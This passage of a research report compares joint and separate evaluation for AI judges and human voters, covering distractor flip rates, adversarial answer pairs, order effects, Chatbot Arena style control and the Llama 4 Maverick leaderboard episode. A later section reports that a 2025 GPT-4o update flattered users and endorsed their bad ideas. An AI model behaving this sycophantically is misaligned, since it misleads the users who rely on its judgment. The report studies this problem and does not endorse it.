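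The distractors may not have caused all of the flips. The average pairwise rate was 35.5% for assertiveness, 35.2% for prolixity and 34.9% for sycophancy, surprisingly similar for three such different changes. One possible reason is that o3-mini is much more capable than the chatbots that wrote the original answers, so its rewrites may have been clearer whatever their tone. The researchers told it not to correct mistakes, but they didn't test a neutral rewrite. Clearer rewrites wouldn't explain the gap between the modes, because the judges saw the same rewrites in both.

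### Robustness or insensitivity

A judge whose scores rarely differ will also resist distractors. Suppose a judge's underlying estimate is 5.2 for the better of two answers and 5.0 for the worse one, and a confident tone adds 0.3. When the judge compares the two, it picks the better answer, but it switches to the worse one if only that answer has a confident tone. When it scores them separately in whole numbers, both get a 5 whether or not the worse answer sounds confident, so the distractor doesn't change the pointwise scores, but those scores also don't reflect the difference in quality.

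Ties could affect the flip rates in another way. If two MT-Bench answers had the same score at the start, neither was the loser, and it isn't clear how the researchers counted such pairs. If three-quarters of pairs tied and the researchers counted them all as not flipping, the 9% flip rate would rise to 36% among pairs that had a winner, about the same as the pairwise rate.

The best evidence that pointwise scoring is really robust comes from answers of unequal quality. Tripathi and colleagues produced answers that broke one, two or all three formatting instructions, made them more assertive, and paired each with a plain answer that followed every instruction. The two large models, acting as judges, identified the better answer well in both modes before the assertive tone was added, especially when the other answer broke several instructions. Adding the tone sharply reduced pairwise accuracy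 when the worse answer broke one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same. A judge that gave every answer the same score would have failed this test, because a verdict was correct only if the better answer scored higher.

So the pointwise scores were not merely insensitive, at least on a task that suits them. Formatting is easy to judge alone, since a judge can count paragraphs without seeing another answer. Under the evaluability hypothesis, comparison should therefore add little. Pointwise scores might do worse on qualities that are harder to judge alone.

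The researchers also tested whether a developer could exploit the distractors to climb a leaderboard. They ranked the six chatbots on MT-Bench using each mode, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones more assertive. These chatbots rose considerably under pairwise comparison, while the pointwise ranking changed less. The pointwise ranking's stability is not very useful, though, because it had initially placed GPT-4, clearly the most capable of the six, in the bottom three.

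In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a stronger judge, GPT-5, on 7,000 pairs of answers to requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. When GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of pairs tied, but only 3.9% tied when it compared the two answers directly. Counting a tie as half right, its verdicts matched the dataset's reference scores 60.5% of the time with separate scores and 80.6% with comparisons.

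The most informative pairs are the 3,662 in which GPT-5's separate scores tied but the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared these answers side by side, it was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect differences that many of the ties had hidden. A finer scale probably wouldn't have solved the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores.

Landesberg did not add distractors, and if the reference scores are higher for polished answers, a judge could match them by favoring polish too. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which raised the overall accuracy.

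*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) also found that comparison worked better than scoring for two judges, Flash and Flash-Lite. Flash, the stronger judge, ranked items more accurately than Flash-Lite but scored them less accurately, because it gave so many items a 0 or a 9 that half the pairs tied.

Pairwise judges pick a winner even when they may have no real preference. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparisons on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time. Allowing ties doesn't always solve this. Tripathi and colleagues let their judges declare a tie, but the judges rarely did.

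### Answers written to mislead a judge

An earlier study suggests that the better mode depends on the answers being judged. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) compared AI verdicts with human ones on two datasets: 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench, and 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer looks good but fails to do what the request asked. The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with people. The columns headed "separate reasoning" show results for the researchers' proposed remedy.

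| Judge | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise | Adversarial, separate reasoning | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise | Ordinary, separate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

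Pointwise scoring did better than pairwise comparison on the adversarial pairs but worse on the ordinary ones. Ties can't explain its advantage on the adversarial pairs, because there the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, and such averages almost never tie. This is further evidence that separate evaluation can be more robust. For the ordinary answers they used the raw scores, so ties may have contributed to the poor pointwise results.

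On adversarial pairs, the advantage of scoring each answer separately over comparing the two side by side shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o. It may be smaller still for current models, which are far more capable.

The judges often noticed the flaw and chose the flawed answer anyway. The researchers asked them to explain the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, then read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer. But some of the "wrong" verdicts are debatable. One request was for a witty headline about a study finding that spinach can increase intelligence. Humans preferred a question about whether spinach was "just another leafy green", while the judge chose a pun that stated the finding.

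The proposed remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge write an analysis of each answer without seeing the other, then compare the answers using both analyses. This resembles Hsee and Zhang's advice to people buying loudspeakers. Jeong and colleagues report that PREPAIR improved accuracy on the adversarial pairs by an average of 24.48% relative to each of six models' original accuracy, or about 11 percentage points. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. On ordinary answers, the method made little difference to two of the four judges and lowered the accuracy of the other two by about 3 points.

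Analyzing the answers separately seems to help. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54.2% on the adversarial pairs when it analyzed each answer separately, but only 37.6% when it used the same format with both answers in view. The extra analyses take more computing time, but developers can reuse them if an answer appears in several comparisons.

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) reports a similar result from a gambling experiment. The researchers showed models the payouts of slot machines in fixed pairs, then had them choose between machines in new pairings. GPT-4 Turbo tended to favor a machine that had been the better of its original pair, even over one that paid about $3 more. Stating in the prompt how much more each machine had paid than its partner made this bias stronger. With that information, another model, Llama-2-70B, chose a machine averaging $18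 over one averaging $33 in 24 of 30 runs. The bias disappeared when the researchers had the models estimate each machine's payout before choosing.

### Agreement between judges and order effects

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how reliably AI judges can tell which of several language models is better. If only one judge scores the answers, adding more questions can't remove that judge's idiosyncratic preference for certain models. Reliability therefore has a ceiling:

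Ceiling = V / (V + D)

V is how much the models' true scores vary, and D is how much judges disagree about which models are better. If D is as large as V, reliability cannot exceed 0.5, no matter how many questions the benchmark has.

When nine judges scored answers from 0 to 5, the ceiling was between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the benchmark. In a separate test, four judges compared models' answers with those of GPT-4o mini. D was about a seventieth of V, and the ceiling was 0.986. This pairwise test was much smaller, with 11 models in the main analysis instead of about 40, but the 95% interval for the ceiling still ran from 0.934 to 1. The advantage of pairwise comparison also depends on the judges, as six current judges had pointwise ceilings between 0.80 and 0.93. As with human raters, the judges may agree closely because they share a bias.

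Comparison also introduced an order effect. A model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. Anand collected 53 published claims that one model had a higher win rate than another, and the order effect was 1.23 times the median difference of 7.0 points. The effect varied between models, reaching 25 points for one of them. Testing each pair in both orders cancels the average effect, but only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit reported controlling the order.

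The size of the order effect depends on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found a very small effect for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that judging each pair in both orders reduced three models' accuracy on adversarial pairs by 6.5 to 11.1 points, perhaps because conflicting verdicts became ties.

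Some verdicts change by chance alone. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each of 29 close comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI models. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. That figure includes some order effects, because the order within each pair varied at random. The 35% flip rate in Tripathi and colleagues' study is probably less affected by chance, because they combined both orders and used the model's probabilities for each verdict instead of sampling one verdict.

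### Ranking papers and choosing a threshold

Comparison can also appear to improve judgment when it has mainly changed where the scores fall. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o mini assess the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. In one method, the model rated each paper from 1 to 10. In another, it compared papers in pairs. The researchers converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players, and stretched the ratings to fill the same 1 to 10 scale.

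The two methods ranked the papers about equally well. Ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with reviewers' scores, and comparisons had a correlation of 0.41. But when the researchers counted any score below 6 as a rejection, only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6 were rejected using ratings, compared with 66.4% using comparisons. Almost every paper passed under the ratings method because the model had rated 97% of them between 6 and 8.

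Huang and Zhou then repeated the analysis on all 11,513 scored submissions, giving each method its own threshold that rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores did. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for the ratings rose from 0.004 to 0.112, higher than the comparisons' 0.079. The comparisons' earlier advantage therefore came from where their scores fell relative to the threshold rather than from better ordering, partly because the Elo ratings had been stretched to fill the scale. Both methods were less accurate than rejecting every paper, so neither was good enough to make decisions.

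This seems to conflict with Landesberg's finding that comparison revealed differences that separate scores did not show. But GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o mini, and the two studies used comparison differently. Landesberg tested direct comparisons of two answers to one request, while Huang and Zhou inferred each paper's rank from about ten comparisons with other papers, many on different subjects. Huang and Zhou also found that averaging five separate ratings of each paper raised the correlation with reviewers from 0.40 to 0.48. Repeated rating may therefore recover some of the detail lost in a single coarse rating, without any comparison.

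Another of Huang and Zhou's methods isolates the evaluation mode better, because it kept the 1–10 scale but had the model rate five papers together. These joint ratings agreed with reviewers slightly less than the separate ones did, with a correlation of 0.39. However, among 126 papers with citation data, they predicted citation counts better (0.38 compared with 0.24). Huang and Zhou regard this as a lead to follow up, given the small sample.

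### Newer judges

Several 2026 studies tested whether newer judges prefer longer answers, with mixed results. All 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, including GPT-5.4, showed almost no such preference when comparing MT-Bench answers. *Judging the Judges* used padded answers and found that Gemini Pro, Flash and Llama models favored them, a Claude model favored the shorter originals, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Natural differences in length may matter less than deliberate padding. Neither result shows whether comparison made a preference stronger, because that requires a matching test in which judges score each answer separately.

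*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges of speech recordings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, in both modes. Fifteen people also compared some of the recordings. The table shows how often the people and five of the AI judges preferred the altered recording, with a tie counted as half.

| Altered recording | AI judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 58% | 61% |
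| Richer wording with the same meaning | 71% | 55% |
| Happy delivery instead of neutral | 53% | 41% |
| Sad delivery instead of neutral | 40% | 22% |

Padding the shorter recording with silence or repeating its words did not make it win, so length alone does not explain the preference for richer wording.

These effects were usually clearer when judges compared recordings side by side. One judge, SQ-LLM, preferred the louder version of a recording in comparisons but gave both versions identical scores when it rated them separately, which again looks like insensitivity. But one distractor, the speaker's emotion, significantly affected even the separate scores of four of the five judges tested on it.

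People liked louder recordings at least as much as the AI judges did, but they cared less about rich wording and disliked happy delivery. An AI judge's biases therefore don't reliably predict people's, even when both listen to the same recordings. People only judged the recordings side by side, so the study can't show whether comparison changed their preferences.

In research on AI judges, "joint evaluation" can also mean checking one answer against several criteria at once, without comparing it to another answer. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that this can change verdicts too.

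### Classic problems given to language models

Some researchers have given language models the kinds of problems psychologists give to people. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. They described the ratings with a curve in which feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power. Ten times as much money produces ten times the feeling if the power is 1, but only about 1.6 times the feeling if it is 0.2.

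For the two models tested in every condition, average power was between 0.16 and 0.20 when each amount appeared in its own prompt, and between 0.87 and 0.98 when all the amounts appeared together. When the models rated the amounts one at a time with their earlier ratings in view, average power fell between these two ranges, which supports Hsee and colleagues' view that joint and separate evaluation are the ends of a continuum.

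The result resembles that of Hsee and Zhang's poetry experiment, in which the number of buyers mattered much more to students who compared several sales figures than to those who saw only one. But almost all the models rated gains more intensely than equal losses when they saw one amount at a time, whereas people doing the same task rate them about equally.

The less-is-better effect also appears in some models. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) gave Hsee's scarf-and-coat problem to a GPT model and found an extremely large effect. But such answers can be fragile. On a different problem, about how much praise a company chairman deserved, the model usually answered "A Lot of Praise", but when the order of the answer options was reversed, 96.3% of runs chose "No Praise". Hundreds of runs of one model may also all share the same quirk, so they are not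 equivalent to a survey of hundreds of people.

Models also differ from one another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people with six models on a set of "less is more" problems. On the first problem, people's average ratings were about 0.8 points higher in the second condition than in the first. The difference was 1.8 points for Qwen 2.5 Max, zero for DeepSeek V4-Flash, and 0.4 points in the opposite direction for DeepSeek V3-0324. A researcher who tested only one of these three models could have concluded that people's ratings are higher, the same, or lower in the second condition, depending on the model.

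Even when a model's choices change as people's do, the cause may differ. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, offered 12 models a choice between standard and premium versions of various products. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase. According to a theory related to the salience model, people do this because they pay more attention to quality and less to price. But among the ten models the researchers could test for these changes in attention, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both, about what would be expected if each change were equally likely to go either way.

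A model's stated values may also be inconsistent with each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for single items and how much money would make that person indifferent to exchanging one item for another. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should want $10 to accept the second in place of the first. The models' answers did not fit any single set of values, so a developer who uses a model to estimate someone's preferences may get different results from the two kinds of question.

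Experiments on models can show that comparison changes judgments even in a system with no reputation to protect and no memory between prompts, but not how much embarrassment or memory contributes to the same pattern in people. They are also an inexpensive way to find answers worth showing to human judges. Tripathi and colleagues had no human judges, but the formatting errors in their answers are easy to verify, so the same answers would suit a similar experiment with people.

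## Records from services that collect votes and ratings

Public services have collected far more judgments of AI outputs than any of these experiments, and the judgments come from people asking their own questions. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. By June 2026, it had collected more than 82 million votes.

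### From votes to a ranking

On Arena, a visitor types a request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names, as Arena's *How It Works* explains. Visitors can also call a tie or say that both answers are bad. Votes cast after the names appear don't affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

The site fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes. This gives each language model a single strength that covers all its answers, whereas a reward model gives each output its own value. The site reports strengths on a scale similar to Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead implies winning about 64% of the time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site removes many repeated requests before fitting the formula, as well as conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name.

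### Holding style constant

In August 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was much better. LMSYS, the group then running the site, suspected that voters were rewarding long answers with a lot of formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes its remedy, style control, which adds differences in style to the formula:

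P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄)))

Here r is a model's strength, and the four z terms are differences between the answers in length, lists, headers and bold text. Each w is the weight voters seem to give one of these differences. To calculate z for length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS then normalizes the differences so that the weights are comparable.

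The regression estimates the strengths and the weights together. Ranking models by r alone then gives the order the formula would predict if both answers always had the same length and formatting. The table shows the weights from 2024 and from LMArena's April 2025 analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added emoji and tone.

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
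|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only (2024) | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only (2024) | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting (2024) | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length, formatting, emoji and tone (2025) | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

Length has the largest effect. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, then an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins 56% of the time when the models are equally strong. An answer that exceeds the other by one standard deviation in lists wins only 51% of the time. Lists seem to matter more when the formula leaves out length, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

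An edge of 56% sounds small, but it's worth about 43 points on the site's scale to a model that always has it. That is enough to move a model several places when many have similar scores. These were some of the largest changes in the overall ranking in 2024, along with the change for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
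| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

On a set of harder requests, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

These changes show how closely style is tied to votes, but not how much of a model's success is undeserved. The formula gives each model its own strength, so the length weight depends on how a model's results vary when its answers are longer or shorter than usual relative to its rivals'. An answer may be longer because it has more content. LMSYS gives the example of working through a problem step by step, which lengthens an answer and may also improve it. In such cases, style control would remove some of the credit the model had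 earned.

The effect of tone is also hard to separate from the effect of correctness. In the 2025 analysis, very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But LMArena's example of a negative answer also gets a riddle wrong. Asked how many sisters Sally has if each of her three brothers has two sisters, the model criticizes the wording of the question and then answers seven instead of one, so a voter could have rejected the answer for its arithmetic. The best tone also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "Roast me".

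### The method in 2026

Arena still uses style control, but in August 2025 it stopped doing so by default for search, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. In April 2026 it released the full history of its rankings, with and without style control, for text, images that users upload, search and documents.

The site has since corrected for other influences in the same way. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into side-by-side battles. The votes favored the answer on the left, so order effects occur with human voters as well as AI judges. They also favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Since May the formula has included a term for each effect. Scale AI, which runs a similar service, also corrects for how long answers take to load (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025).

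In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, which provided a more direct check on whether people vote for good answers. AI agents searched the web to check more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. In each battle, the model whose claims were more likely to be true on average won on factuality. By default, the ranking gives these results a weight of 25% and votes 75%.

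Models that did better in votes were only slightly more factual. Part of the reason may be the scoring rule, under which an answer with one true claim scores higher than an answer with nine true claims and one false one, though many readers would sensibly prefer the second. The rule also never penalizes a model for making no claims. Even so, the weak relationship fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that people who see two answers still miss factual errors. Arena gives a similar reason for the new ranking, saying that votes may not always reflect accuracy because checking facts by hand is slow.

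### Llama 4 Maverick

Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. That score came from a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. TechCrunch reported that researchers had noticed that the experimental version, unlike the released one, gave long-winded answers and used many emoji. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

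In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, added the released version to the ranking and promised to revise its policies.

The episode doesn't clearly show that style can win votes for a poor model, although it is often treated as proof. LMArena's launch announcement ranked the experimental version fifth under style control, only three places lower than without it. Differences in length and formatting therefore explain little of the 30-place gap between the versions. The experimental version may have had a more appealing tone, or its answers may have been better in other ways. It fell in the ranking when LMArena controlled for length, formatting, emoji and tone together. Emoji alone probably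 didn't help much, since their estimated weight was close to zero (−0.004).

The preference also lasted beyond the first weeks. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's ranking software, includes an example that ranks models without style control, and the experimental version came ninth. The example uses 140,000 conversations, which date from April to July 2025 according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Voters didn't know which model they were judging, so the bad publicity could not easily have affected their votes.

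The current rules make it harder to advertise one model's score and release another. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants a model ranked before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. Arena also labels pre-release scores "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. But developers may test several unnamed versions and release whichever wins the most votes, even if voters preferred it for poor reasons.

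### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem that month with feedback on single answers. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

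A thumbs-up is close to separate evaluation, though users may remember earlier answers. The case therefore suggests that people can still reward pleasing but poor answers when they judge them one at a time. A user who asks whether a business plan is sound may have no way to tell that an answer praising the plan is wrong.

OpenAI's tests before the release support the same conclusion. The company ran A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of a model, so most users judge one version without seeing the other's answer. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favorable test results and released the update.

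This is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data than it may seem, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward. Users who press the buttons may also differ from those who don't. Nor does the case show that comparisons would have worked better. Seeing a frank answer beside a flattering one might make the flattery obvious, or it might make the frank answer seem unkind.

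### Testing both modes

Arena's votes show that style is associated with winning comparisons, and the GPT-4o case shows that people can reward flattery without a comparison. Neither shows whether comparison makes style more influential, because each record covers only one evaluation mode. Arena's one-model chats have no voting, and OpenAI has not published side-by-side votes on the same answers that users rated with thumbs. Comparing Arena's votes with OpenAI's ratings wouldn't answer this question, since the users, models, requests and response scales all differ.

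In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. If voters still saw every answer in pairs, such a trial could show that style changes how people vote, but not that comparison contributes to the effect. Tripathi and colleagues' leaderboard test covered both joint and separate evaluation, but its judges were AI models.

An equivalent test with people would use a plain answer and a version with the same content but more words, more formatting or a warmer tone. Researchers would randomly assign each person to see the plain answer, the styled answer, or both in random order. Everyone would rate each answer they saw from 0 to 100, so only the evaluation mode would differ.

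Suppose people who see only one answer give the styled answer an average rating of 72 and the plain one 66, while people who see both give them 75 and 63. Style then raises the average rating by 6 points in separate evaluation and 12 in joint evaluation, so comparison doubles its effect. If the gap in joint evaluation were 2 points, comparison would reduce the effect.

Researchers could plant known errors in some of the styled answers to test whether such a change does harm. They could also ask another group to choose between the two answers instead of rating them, to show how much the response scale matters.

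The test need not be large. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and one person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, about 400 people in each of the three main groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point change in the influence of style. Detecting smaller effects, or getting separate results for different kinds of request, would require more people.

If Arena chooses at random which 10% of one-model chats to turn into battles, it is already randomly assigning people to separate or joint evaluation. To compare the two, it would need to add the same rating scale to both kinds of session and hide the model's name in both, because people in ordinary chats currently choose the model themselves.
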